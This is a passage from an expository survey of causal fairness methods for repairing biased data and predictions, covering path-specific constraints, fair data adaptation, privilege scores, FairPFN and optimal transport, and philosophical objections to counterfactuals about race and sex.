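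$$D(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{P^*(v)},$$

where $P^*$ is the fair distribution. In practice, they fit a statistical model by maximum likelihood while keeping the unfair path-specific effect within chosen limits. This suits data with many or continuous variables, for which complete probability tables would be too large. It also allows the repair to change the models of intermediate variables, so the result can be closer to the original data than if only the outcome's model changed.

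Nabi and Shpitser object to Zhang and colleagues' approach mainly because new applicants come from the unrepaired distribution. They therefore predict from only the variables whose distribution the repair left unchanged, and average over the others. This protects against the failure seen with the Dutch census, but it can discard most of the information a lender wants. In the loan example, a repair that constrains the models of postcode, income and lending leaves only race for prediction, so everyone in a racial group would get the same score.

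They tested the method on two datasets. In Compas, they removed the direct effect of race on reoffending, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% when they simply dropped race. In Adult, they removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, below the roughly 75% they would have got by predicting a low income for everyone.

A statistical model can also satisfy the limits without being fair. Nabi and Shpitser simulated data with a direct effect of 3.01 and fitted a deliberately wrong outcome model, constrained to keep the effect between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect estimated from that model was within the limits, but a method that tolerates errors in the outcome model still gave an estimate of 3.07.

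### Later versions of the fair world

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, made the fitting easier by rewriting the regression so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient. For a direct effect, with $x$ for the other variables and $c$ equal to 1 in $c^+$ and 0 in $c^-$, the equation is

$$E[y \mid c, x] = f(c, x) - \bar f(c) + w_0 + w_1 c$$

Here $\bar f(c)$ is the average of $f(c,x)$ when $x$ is distributed as in $c^-$. The first two terms cancel on average, so $w_1$ is the direct effect, and setting $w_1$ to zero removes the effect.

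Including new applicants in the fit, with their outcomes missing, also avoids discarding information about them, but the model then has to be refitted whenever someone applies. A further change gives the records adjustable weights. In a simulation, the mean squared error was 3.50 for the original method, 3.38 for the rewritten regression and 1.17 for the weighted version, compared with 1.00 for a model with no fairness constraint.

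Weighting lowers the error but may make the predictions less fair. The weights make the average unfair effect zero in a reweighted population, but it may not be zero among the people who actually apply. An error so close to the unfair model's suggests that the predictions still contain much of the unfair effect.

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) extends the fair world from predicting outcomes to choosing decisions. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, return to prediction and derive explicit formulas for the most accurate fair predictor. For squared error, the formula is

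$$\psi^*(x) = \psi(x) - \Theta\,\frac{D(x)}{E[D^2]}$$

where $\psi$ is the most accurate unconstrained prediction, $\Theta$ is its unfair effect, $x$ now includes the protected attribute, and $D(x)$ measures how strongly the effect depends on the predictions for people like $x$. The formula shows who pays for the correction. If the analyst removes only the direct effect from the loan example, every member of $c^-$ gains 3 points. Members of $c^+$ lose 1 point if they have a good postcode and a high income, but 13.5 points if they have neither.

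The average direct effect is then zero, but $c^+$ is still 6 points ahead among applicants with a good postcode and a high income, and 6.5 points behind among those with neither.

### Ranking unfair links

Repairing a dataset doesn't change the conditions that produced it. *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal* (Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran, 2021) is meant to help agencies with limited budgets decide which of those conditions to address first. If much of the unfairness in bail decisions comes from the effect of race on literacy, for example, scholarships may help more than new rules for judges.

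They treat every arrow leaving a protected attribute as potentially unfair. For each arrow, they convert the average direct effect into a positive number called the edge flow, and model each probability table as a function of the flows into it. The unfairness of an arrow $e$ is the average change in the table when its flow is set to zero, per unit of flow:

$$\mu_e = E\left[\frac{|f(\text{with flow } e) - f(\text{without flow } e)|}{\text{flow } e}\right]$$

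An arrow's priority is a weighted sum of $\mu_e$ and the rate at which an upper bound on total unfairness falls as $\mu_e$ falls. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that total unfairness is zero when every $\mu_e$ is zero.

Their repair minimises the sum of all the $\mu_e$ plus the squared distance from the original distribution. This avoids the need for separate constraints, whose number can grow quickly in Zhang and colleagues' programme. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combined groups, so the programme needs 39 comparisons with a single reference group. Comparing each attribute separately needs only eight, but could miss discrimination against, say, older black women.

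The new repair also has no tolerance threshold, which Ravishankar and colleagues consider an advantage because any threshold is subjective. But with a threshold, the analyst at least knows how much unfairness may remain. Adding unfairness to squared distance only hides the choice of how to weigh them, and the two quantities have very different scales. In Zhang and colleagues' first repair of the Adult dataset, the squared distance was about one millionth, so even slight unfairness would outweigh it.

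Ravishankar and colleagues tested parts of the method on 625 simulated versions of a bail system, but not the repair itself. When the arrows were only slightly unfair, the upper bound and the total unfairness fell together. When other arrows were more unfair, lowering the bound no longer reliably lowered the total, so the ranking is least dependable when several very unfair arrows share the same budget.

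## Rewriting individual records to their counterfactual values

A bank that replaces its lending rule still has records in which applicants from $c^-$ live in worse areas and earn less. Fair data adaptation, which Plečko and Meinshausen introduced in 2019, replaces those values and the decisions in each person's record with the ones they would have had as a member of a chosen baseline group. To compute these, the method assumes that people would have kept their rank, which no data can confirm.

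### From rank to new value

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline group and enter it as everyone's protected attribute.
2. Leave admissible attributes unchanged, along with any variable that the protected attribute doesn't influence.
3. Put the remaining variables in causal order, so that each comes after its direct causes.
4. For the first variable, find each person's rank among people with the same direct causes, including the protected attribute.
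5. Replace the person's value with the one at that rank in the baseline group, among people whose direct causes have the rewritten values. Then repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next variable.

Suppose women's incomes (in thousands) follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. Men's incomes follow one with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 8, and men are the baseline. A woman who earns 35 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, at the 84th percentile. A man at the 84th percentile earns 36 + 8 = 44, so her income becomes 44. Women with lower incomes gain less because men's incomes are more spread out. A woman who earns 30 moves to 36, and a woman who earns 20 stays at 20, which is two standard deviations below the mean in both distributions.

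Savings come next and depend on both sex and income. Suppose women save 20% of their income on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and men save 25%, with a standard deviation of 3. The woman who earns 35 has savings of 8, which is half a standard deviation above the average of 7 for women with her income and puts her at the 69th percentile. The algorithm finds the same percentile among men who earn 44, whose average is 11, so her savings become 11 + 1.5 = 12.5. If the analyst had declared income admissible, she would have kept her income of 35, and her savings would have risen only to 10.25.

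In symbols, with $f$ for a variable's mechanism, $u$ for the person's rank and a tilde for rewritten values, each new value is

$$\tilde x = f(\widetilde{pa}_x, u_x)$$

Real data rarely follow such tidy curves. Plečko and Meinshausen estimate the ranks with quantile regression forests, collections of decision trees that predict a whole distribution instead of an average.

An attribute can also be partly admissible. In one example, race affects people's prior convictions partly through how heavily the police patrol their neighborhoods. An analyst who objects only to the policing can look up a new number of convictions using the rewritten level of policing but the person's real race.

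If there are no admissible attributes, the rewritten data have the same distribution in both groups. Any downstream model that uses them satisfies demographic parity, even if the assumption about ranks is wrong. The assumption matters for the stronger claim that each person receives the prediction they would have received as a member of the baseline group. Hidden common causes can invalidate both guarantees, which Plečko and Meinshausen consider the method's biggest limitation.

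### Random assignment for discrete variables

A rank identifies a single value only if the variable is continuous. In the loan example, 60% of $c^-$ have a poor postcode, and the records provide no way to rank them. If $c^+$ is the baseline, only 20% may have a poor postcode after the rewriting. The algorithm therefore gives a good postcode to a random two-thirds of those with a poor one. Similarly, it gives a high income to one-third of low earners.

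The lottery also affects the loan decisions. The bank refused 80% of applicants from $c^-$ with a poor postcode and a low income. If one of these refused applicants draws a good postcode and a high income, the algorithm compares her with members of $c^+$ who have both, of whom the bank refused 10%. Her refusal then becomes an approval with probability 7/8. If she draws a poor postcode and a low income, that probability is 1/8, even though her original record is the same.

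Plečko and Meinshausen considered using averages instead. In their example, 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have some characteristic, so a "lucky" sixth of the people in the other group who lack it must receive it to match the baseline rate. Giving all of those people the value 1/6 would make them indistinguishable, and a yes-or-no classifier would have to accept all of them or none.

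For a variable with several ordered values, such as level of education, the algorithm finds the reassignment that moves people the shortest total distance. For unordered categories, such as occupation, the analyst can first choose an order, for instance by how often people in each category have a positive outcome. Alternatively, the analyst can count every change as equally large, but then several reassignments may be equally good.

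Only people outside the baseline group face the lottery. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest this may be acceptable as positive discrimination if the baseline group is the advantaged one. To share the burden, an analyst can rewrite the data to each baseline in turn, predict the outcome under both and average the two probabilities.

### Why the outcomes need rewriting too

With admissible attributes in the data, rewriting the other features but keeping the original outcomes can leave unfairness behind. Plečko and Meinshausen show this with a linear model. Let $a$ be 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and let

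$$x = \tfrac12 a + u_x, \qquad y = \tfrac12 x + u_y$$

There is also an admissible attribute $r$, which differs between the groups but has no effect on $y$. Rewriting $x$ to the disadvantaged group's level gives $\tilde x = x - \tfrac12 a$. The original outcome is then

$$y = \tfrac12 \tilde x + \tfrac14 a + u_y$$

The rewritten feature contains no information about group membership, but $r$ does, so a regression of $y$ on $\tilde x$ and $r$ uses $r$ to recover part of the missing $\tfrac14 a$. Suppose the groups are equally large, and $r$ averages 1 higher in the advantaged group, with a standard deviation of ½ within each group. The regression then gives $r$ a coefficient of 1/8, and its predictions are 1/8 higher for the advantaged group. Even if an analyst accepts the influence of $r$, the model is using $r$ as a proxy for group membership.

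Plečko and Meinshausen therefore add a condition, the resolver-induced parity gap. The gap in average predictions must be no larger than the gap that the admissible attributes cause:

$$E[\hat y_{c^+} - \hat y_{c^-}] \le E[y_{c^+} - y_{c^+,\,R_{c^-}}]$$

Here $R_{c^-}$ is the values the admissible attributes would have had in $c^-$. In the linear example the right-hand side is zero, because $r$ doesn't influence the outcome. Rewriting the outcome to $\tilde y = \tfrac12 \tilde x + u_y$ meets the condition, because $r$ doesn't help predict $\tilde y$ once $\tilde x$ is known. Training on entirely original data and then applying the model to rewritten applicants also works, but training on original outcomes with rewritten features does not.

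The condition covers predicted probabilities but not the decisions that someone makes from them. In another of their examples, the average probabilities differ by 16 points, all of it through an admissible attribute. Accepting everyone above 50% widens the gap to about 71 points. (Plečko and Meinshausen print a gap of about 100, but the amount of noise they specify gives 71.)

### New applicants

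A model trained on rewritten records must be given rewritten inputs. If the woman on 35 applied for a loan and the bank didn't adjust her income, the model would treat her like a man on 35, who is only at the 45th percentile. The bank has to transform her data first, which requires knowing her sex. The R package *fairadapt*, available on CRAN, implements the method and therefore processes both training and test data. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) builds on the method with formulas that an analyst can apply to new people without recalculating anything.

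Rewriting individual records is the hardest step to defend legally, because the US bans adjusting employment test scores. When variables are discrete, the random draw also applies to new applicants, so two women with identical records could receive different decisions.

### Results on Adult and Compas

In simulations, Plečko and Meinshausen made five features admissible one at a time. With each addition, the predictions became more accurate, but the parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, grew. The predictions also came closer to calibration, where people with the same predicted probability have the same actual rate of positive outcomes in both groups. An analyst who chooses the admissible attributes therefore also chooses how to trade off demographic parity against calibration.

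Plečko and Meinshausen then compared fair data adaptation, without admissible attributes, with ordinary random forests and two established fairness methods. On Adult, no competitor had both higher accuracy and a smaller parity gap. On Compas, only reweighing, which gives some records more influence in training, was slightly better on both. The Adult result comes from a selected sample of 26,052 of the dataset's 48,842 people. Women in the full dataset tend to be younger than the men and are more often black, which contradicts the assumed graph, so they kept only white people and matched the men's ages to the women's.

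In the rewritten Compas data, with white defendants as the baseline, a 30-year-old non-white man with 17 prior offences and no juvenile record ends up with 13 prior offences. Another man, with 20 prior offences and two juvenile felonies, ends up with 11 prior offences and no juvenile felonies. The second man now has the shorter record because the algorithm ranks each man's prior offences among people with a similar juvenile record. Such changes make sense if the racial difference in recorded offences comes from unequal policing, but to the extent that the men committed the offences, the new records understate them.

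### Rank-preserving interventional distributions

Estimating a full distribution for every combination of causes takes a lot of data. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, propose a simpler calculation. For income, with age as its only other cause, it works as follows:

1. Fit one model that predicts women's incomes from age, and another for men.
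2. Calculate each person's residual, the difference between their real income and their own group's prediction.
3. Rank each woman's residual among all the women's residuals.
4. Find the men's residual at the same rank.
5. Add it to the income that the men's model predicts for her age.

The calculation needs only two models of averages, but it assumes that incomes are equally spread out at every age. For a yes-or-no variable, Bothmann and colleagues rewrite a probability score instead of drawing a value at random, and convert the score to a yes or no only when necessary. Their target is the ideal world described earlier, in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, so they treat no attributes as admissible.

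They tested the method in 1,000 simulations of a credit dataset with 10,000 training records each, once with the correct graph and once with a graph missing the arrow from gender to age. The table gives the gap between men's and women's average predictions, in percentage points, with the range that covers 95% of the simulations.

| | No repair | Residual method | Fair data adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
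| Correct graph | 11.2 (9.7 to 12.8) | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.2) | 0.1 (−2.7 to 2.9) |
| Missing arrow | 17.2 (15.7 to 18.9) | 3.6 (2.0 to 5.1) | 5.6 (2.4 to 8.8) |

With the correct graph, both methods removed the gap on average, but the results of fair data adaptation varied about twice as much from one dataset to the next. The residual method was also better at identifying which individuals gender had affected most, with a rank correlation of 0.89 with the truth, compared with 0.81 for fair data adaptation. But it had an advantage because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data, and real data would not match them so closely. The missing arrow harmed both methods, since neither corrected the women's ages.

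Using women as the baseline also brought the gap close to zero, but it shifted everyone's predictions. Bothmann and colleagues recommend rewriting the smaller group's records to match the larger group, because there are more data for the larger group. This makes statistical sense, but the baseline also determines how many loans a bank will make, so the choice shouldn't depend on sample size alone.

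On the German credit data, young women gained most. The repair changed one 22-year-old's savings from small to not small and raised her predicted chance of being a good risk from 58% to 79%. Her real savings are still small, so the 79% applies to the ideal world, and a bank that relies on it takes on a risk that the model doesn't measure. Accuracy for women rose from 71% to 75%, but the 75% was measured against rewritten outcomes. The test set also had only 200 people, about 31% of them women, so the rise amounts to two or three more correct predictions.

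### Privilege scores

An auditor can also use rewritten records to estimate how much a protected attribute has helped or harmed each person. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, define a person's score as the prediction from their real record minus the prediction that a model trained on rewritten data gives for their rewritten record:

$$\delta = \hat\pi(x) - \hat\varphi(\tilde x)$$

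In an invented example, a bank's model gives Amina a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage. In a world without gender effects, it would be 97%, so her score is the difference, −67 points. Resampling the data many times and repeating the whole calculation each time gives a confidence interval of −90 to −55 points.

They also divide the score among causal paths. They correct the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each correction changes the prediction. Amina's field of study accounts for −25 points and her lack of a leadership role for −12. The remaining −30 come from the difference between the two models, which could reflect direct discrimination or an unrecorded mediator.

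In simulations with 1,000 records and the correct graph, the estimated scores were almost unbiased, and intervals meant to contain the true score 90% of the time did so about 97% of the time. When the graph lacked an arrow, fair data adaptation overestimated the scores by 3.7 points on average, while the residual method stayed within 0.1.

Bothmann and colleagues analysed 14,758 mortgage applications from Louisiana in 2022. Non-white applicants had an average score of −24.9 points. Loan size, loan purpose and the applicant's debts explained only 6.7 of these points, and no recorded path explains the remaining 18 or so. This is weak evidence of discrimination by lenders, because the analysis included neither income nor credit history. Comparing regions may be more informative. With the recorded features held constant, white applicants' scores were 22 points higher than non-white applicants'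 in Louisiana, 10 in Wisconsin and 4 in New York county.

Among 22,407 law students, black students had an average score of −14.9 points for passing the bar exam, of which 11.1 came through the LSAT, the law school admission test. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. That follows only if whatever raises the scores also improves the skills that the bar exam tests. Coaching in test technique, for example, might equalise LSAT scores without improving those skills.

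### Learning the correction from simulated causal models

All these methods need a causal graph. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without one by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 1.5 million simulated causal mechanisms. For each mechanism, a program generates a dataset in which a protected attribute influences the other variables. It then removes every arrow that leaves the protected attribute and regenerates the outcomes. The transformer learns to predict these fair outcomes from the biased dataset.

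To use FairPFN, an analyst supplies a real dataset and marks the protected column. The network returns corrected predictions without further training, and the records stay as they are. In effect, it averages over the causal models $\phi$ that could have produced the biased data $D$:

$$p(\tilde y \mid x, D) \propto \int p(\tilde y \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

The assumptions are now in $p(\phi)$, the mix of models in the simulation. If two graphs fit the data equally well, their weights depend on how often the simulation produced each one, and an analyst can't check those frequencies against what they know about a particular bank.

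Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets. In 40% of them, no competitor had a better combination of fairness and accuracy, even though some had the true causal information. The remaining effect of the protected attribute sometimes reached 20 points, mainly in datasets with fewer than 250 records.

On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of race on the predictions fell below one point. Individual predictions for law students changed by less than 5 points when race changed. For Adult, the largest change is below 20 points in the main text but 75 in an appendix, so some individual predictions may still depend heavily on race. These tests also used counterfactual records from an assumed causal graph, which FairPFN is meant to make unnecessary.

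Robertson and colleagues trained FairPFN for a single protected attribute with two values and no causes of its own. If something else influences the attribute, the network behaves like an ordinary classifier and leaves the bias in place. It also corrects only for the attribute the analyst marks. On the law school data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

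### Averaging across groups instead of choosing a baseline

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, from May 2026, also corrects predictions instead of records, but it needs no baseline group. It takes an existing model's prediction $f(x,c)$ and compares people who share a hidden trait $v$, such as academic ability. Suppose that, among equally able students, the one at the 84th percentile of predicted grades has 70 in one group and 60 in the other. If the groups are the same size, both students receive 65. In general,

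$$f_{\text{fair}}(x,c) = \sum_{c'} w_{c'}\, F^{-1}_{v,c'}\big(F_{v,c}(f(x,c))\big)$$

where $F_{v,c}$ converts a prediction into a rank within group $c$, $F^{-1}_{v,c'}$ converts the rank into a prediction for group $c'$, and $w_{c'}$ is that group's share of the population. Of all counterfactually fair predictors, this one has the smallest squared error.

Few people have exactly the same value of the trait, so the method sorts them into intervals. With narrower intervals, it compares more similar people but has fewer of them in each interval. With the best width, the guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ records, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many records. The paper proves that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in the worst case.

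An analyst can also correct the predictions partially by taking a weighted average of the original and fair ones. With equal weights, a quarter of the unfairness remains, and squared error increases by a quarter as much as it would under full correction.

The paper tested the method on more than 21,000 law students, predicting first-year grades with race as the protected attribute. It inferred ability once with an explicit causal model and once with a neural network. The table gives prediction error and unfairness relative to the uncorrected model, which scores 1 on both.

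| Method | Error, causal model | Unfairness, causal model | Error, neural network | Unfairness, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Optimal transport given ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 1.002 | 0.2 |

With the causal model, the new method removed 99% of the measured unfairness and increased the error by about 5%. With the neural network, a fifth of the unfairness remained, and enforcing demographic parity made the unfairness much worse. The measure compares students of equal inferred ability, so its accuracy depends on how well ability is inferred. If unequal schooling lowers black students' inferred ability, the method will treat the resulting difference in grades as fair.

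## Whether the counterfactuals can be trusted

Fair data adaptation raised one woman's income from 35 to 44 because it assumed that she would have had the same rank among men as she has among women. If a high rank among women instead went with an equally low rank among men, she would move from one standard deviation above the women's average to one below the men's, and earn 36 − 8 = 28. The table compares these two assumptions with a third, in which a person's ranks in the two groups are unrelated. The last column is the square root of the average squared change in women's incomes.

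| Ranks | Woman on 20 | Woman on 35 | Women's new mean and standard deviation | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 20 | 44 | 36 and 8 | 6.7 |
| Unrelated | Random, 36 on average | Random, 36 on average | 36 and 8 | 11.2 |
| Reversed | 52 | 28 | 36 and 8 | 14.3 |

All three assumptions reproduce the men's distribution exactly, so no dataset or experiment can show which one is right.

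### What data can and cannot support

Let $u$ be a person's rank, between 0 and 1, and let $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ convert it into a number of standard deviations from the average. Women's incomes are $30 + 5\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$. For men's incomes, the analyst can write either of two equations:

$$i = 36 + 8\,\Phi^{-1}(u) \qquad \text{or} \qquad i = 36 + 8\,\Phi^{-1}(1-u)$$

Since $u$ and $1-u$ are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two equations produce the same overall distribution of incomes but different counterfactual incomes for the woman who earns 35. Loftus and colleagues make the same argument for any invertible transformation of the background term.

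If the graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes, data support conclusions about groups, such as the 26-point effect of race in the loan example. They also bound the number of individuals affected. The bank approves 44% of $c^-$ and would approve 70% if they belonged to $c^+$. These two rates alone imply that between 26% and 56% of $c^-$ would go from refusal to approval, and up to 30% from approval to refusal.

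Group membership can affect every person's decision even when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, half the people would get a positive decision only if they belonged to the first group, and the other half only if they belonged to the second. Both groups have a positive rate of 50%, yet changing any person's group would reverse their decision.

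Loftus and colleagues still think writing down structural equations is useful if the background terms stand for something real that a later study could measure. Suppose a study finds that skill explains 80% of the variation in income within each group, and that people would have been equally skilled as members of the other sex. Then the correlation between a person's income as a woman and as a man must be at least 0.6. Women on 35 would have earned between 40.8 and 44 on average as men, which rules out 28. But the claim that their skill would have been the same is also a counterfactual, and the other 20% of the variation remains untestable.

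### Reasons for preserving ranks

Plečko and Meinshausen give several reasons for assuming that people keep their ranks. One is that this assumption changes the data least, as the last column of the table shows. That is a good property for a repair, but it is little evidence of what would have happened, because discrimination need not have changed people's incomes by the smallest possible amount.

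If two groups have identical distributions, rank preservation leaves everyone's value unchanged, whereas rank reversal would still swap high and low earners. This also favors preservation over reversal, but the argument relies on the assumption that identical distributions mean nobody was affected. The example from Loftus and colleagues shows that this assumption can be false.

Plečko and Meinshausen add that people who are alike in all earlier variables stay in the same order. This mostly restates the assumption rather than supporting it. Suppose the woman on 30 has the same qualifications as the woman on 35 but lost pay after having a child. As a man, she might have earned more than the other woman, yet the algorithm gives her 36 and the other woman 44.

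A better reason is that a person's rank partly reflects genes, upbringing and social circumstances that would have been the same had they been born the other sex, so a positive correlation between the two ranks is plausible. A perfect correlation would require every influence on rank to stay the same, but parents and schools often treat girls and boys differently.

Finally, Plečko and Meinshausen doubt that it could be fair for very successful people to lose their high rank in the counterfactual world. This is a moral argument about which values to assign, and it would support assigning the woman 44 rather than 28 even if she would in fact have earned 28. Rank preservation is easier to defend as a rule for assigning values from a corrected distribution than as a prediction about one person.

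### What survives if the assumption is wrong

Without admissible attributes, rewritten data give both groups the same distribution of predictions even if the assumption about ranks is wrong. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that this remains true with admissible attributes, once they are set to the same values $r$ in both groups:

$$P(\hat y_{c^+,\,r}) = P(\hat y_{c^-,\,r})$$

Only the individual version, $\hat y_{c^+,\,r}(u) = \hat y_{c^-,\,r}(u)$ for each person's background terms $u$, depends on people keeping their ranks.

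Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose rewritten income is above 40. About 31% of men qualify, and so do about 31% of women, those who really earn more than 32.5. The woman on 35 gets a loan. If she would actually have earned 28 as a man, the bank would have refused her as a man, so it has not treated her as it would have treated her male counterpart, even though it approves men and women at the same rate.

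The group-level guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a repair that reversed ranks would also satisfy it. That repair would also approve 31% of women, but it would choose those who earn less than 27.5.

### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person had been of another race or sex. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Race fails this test, but postcode passes because a housing programme could move people at random.

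*Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) instead uses race to help explain why real interventions affect groups differently. On this view, an analyst could ask how a stricter income requirement would affect lending to each racial group, but not how much race itself affects lending. Pearl and others reply that a cause need not be something we can manipulate in practice. For example, the Moon causes tides, although nobody can move it.

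Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks this debate misses the main problem. She argues that comparing two people who are identical except for race requires reducing race to outward signs such as skin colour, when race is a system of social practices and meanings. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an act and judges it. Identifying discrimination therefore requires an account of what race is and a moral theory of fair treatment, as well as a measured difference.

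*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the objection at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one mechanism without changing the others. Suppose someone draws arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that every Catholic could start attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. That is implausible because these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule but do not cause it.

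Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works in the same way. In the Berkeley example, an arrow from sex to department choice represents the association of maths with men as an effect of sex, but they think it is part of what sex means socially. They compare sex discrimination with an admissions officer rejecting people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be irrational or unkind, but it is not wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. Earlobes would gain such significance if society steered people with attached ones away from maths. On this view, the indirect effects of sex help to explain why direct discrimination is wrong, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see little justification for separating direct from indirect effects.

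The same argument applies to race and postcode. If part of being black in a segregated city is being confined to certain neighbourhoods and schools, an arrow from race to postcode or education presents part of race as an effect of race. The bank's 10-point direct effect is then not the effect of race alone, because the calculation holds part of race fixed. Counting more paths as unfair does not avoid the problem, because path-specific methods still switch race between black and white at the top of a graph and trace the effects downwards, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

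The objection is less serious for comparisons between individual applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual Catholics can skip Mass, and in the loan example 40% of $c^-$ have a good postcode. An analyst can therefore compare how the bank treats applicants with equal postcodes and incomes. The objection is more serious for repairs that assume a different society. If good postcodes became equally common in both groups, race might mean something different to loan officers, and their preference for $c^+$ might shrink, but a repair that changes only the postcode table would keep that preference at the full 10 points.

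Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a social category, which researchers could use to ask how the category's meaning would change if its parts changed. They give no method for estimating anything from such a diagram, so it could help researchers choose admissible attributes but could not yet guide a repair.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) argues that counterfactual fairness fits none of the main theories of race that are still credible. Sceptics deny that races exist, so a counterfactual has no race to change. Constructivists think social forces and hierarchies create race, so an analyst can't treat it as a separate trait of a person. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated.

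Seeing race as socially constructed doesn't necessarily rule out counterfactuals about it. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference paper, argues that on many constructivist views it is coherent to ask what would have happened had a person's race been different. Counterfactual fairness also doesn't hold the rest of the person's life fixed, because postcode and income change along with race.

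Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that counterfactuals depend on a vague idea of similarity. Whether a woman called Nora would have got a loan had she not been Latina depends on which other facts about her we keep the same. In a causal model, the precise answer is to keep her background terms the same, but the analyst still has to choose how those terms work in the other group, which is again the choice between 44 and 28. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers state what they take race to be, whom they consulted and what they lose by reducing race to one variable.

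### Intervening on perceived race

Many researchers respond by studying how decisions change when the decision-maker perceives a person's race differently. In an audit study, for instance, they send employers matching applications under names that suggest different races. The corresponding question for the bank is whether its officers would have approved the same file if they had believed the applicant belonged to $c^+$.

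If the records include everything relevant that the officers saw, this question supports repairs that remove the direct effect, such as replacing the lending table or flipping decisions within subgroups. It does not support changing anyone's postcode or income, because a loan officer's perception today did not determine where an applicant lives. An analyst could ask the same question about landlords and employers, but would need records of their decisions. With only the bank's records, the reply covers 10 of the 26 points.

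Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether perceived race is a separate cause either. A prosecutor who perceives a defendant as black may also form beliefs about the defendant's criminal record or social class. Researchers who hold criminal record and social class constant assume either that such beliefs are not part of perceiving race or that acting on them is not discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject empirical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend these assumptions.

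The bank's analyst has to make a similar decision. Officers can read an applicant's income in the file, so they don't need to guess it from race, but they might still use race to guess how reliable the applicant is. If the analyst compares otherwise identical files, the effect of that guess counts as direct discrimination. Leaving it out would be hard to justify, but the decision to count it is moral as well as statistical.

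### Breaking race into components

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a bundle of components, such as skin tone, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change. Slides on the proposal, also titled *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, describe research on skin tone in Latin America and the Caribbean. In Haiti, where most people identify as Afro or Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do. In Guatemala, the categories matter more. A single race column can therefore miss much of the inequality, and how much it misses depends on the country.

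This approach supports repairing the influence of one component. For example, the strict proxy condition from Kilbertus and colleagues would make the bank drop its 20-point weight on postcode, but it involves no change of race. The approach does not support rewriting a whole record to show what the applicant's life would have been like in $c^+$.

Woodward (2026) reaches a similar position in *Race as a Cause*, working within the theory of causal intervention. He accepts that statements such as "race causes income" involve unclear counterfactuals and violate modularity. He would instead study the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage racial groups, and he still regards causal analysis as central to reducing inequality. For the loan graph, this could mean replacing the arrow from race to income with variables for school funding or employers' hiring practices. This is difficult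 in practice because a bank's records rarely contain such variables.

### Treating the graph as a description of disparities

An analyst can also stop claiming that the repair shows what would have happened to anyone. The postcode table then shows only a difference between the groups, which the repair removes because the analyst judges it unjust. The woman's new income of 44 is the value the repair assigns her, and the moral argument for preserving ranks is enough to justify it.

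Bothmann and colleagues make part of the case for this reading. They argue that society may take responsibility for the consequences of ethnicity, such as lower average education, and keep those consequences out of decisions. But they still rely on some causal claims, because they define their ideal world in causal terms.

This reply supports the widest range of repairs of the three. An analyst could replace the lending table, equalise postcodes or rewrite whole records, as long as the aim is to give each group a chosen distribution. The 8 points attributed to postcode are then only the result of a calculation, not a forecast of what desegregation would achieve.

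The drawback is that the repaired data can't show that the bank wronged a particular applicant. Amina's privilege score of −67 points, for example, would measure the difference between her real record and the one a repair assigned to her, not how much being a woman had harmed her. The analyst also loses a principled way to separate the effects of race from differences that merely accompany it, such as the age difference that added 2 points to the gap. The analyst would have to justify removing or keeping each difference on moral grounds.

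## Generating synthetic data with unfair links cut

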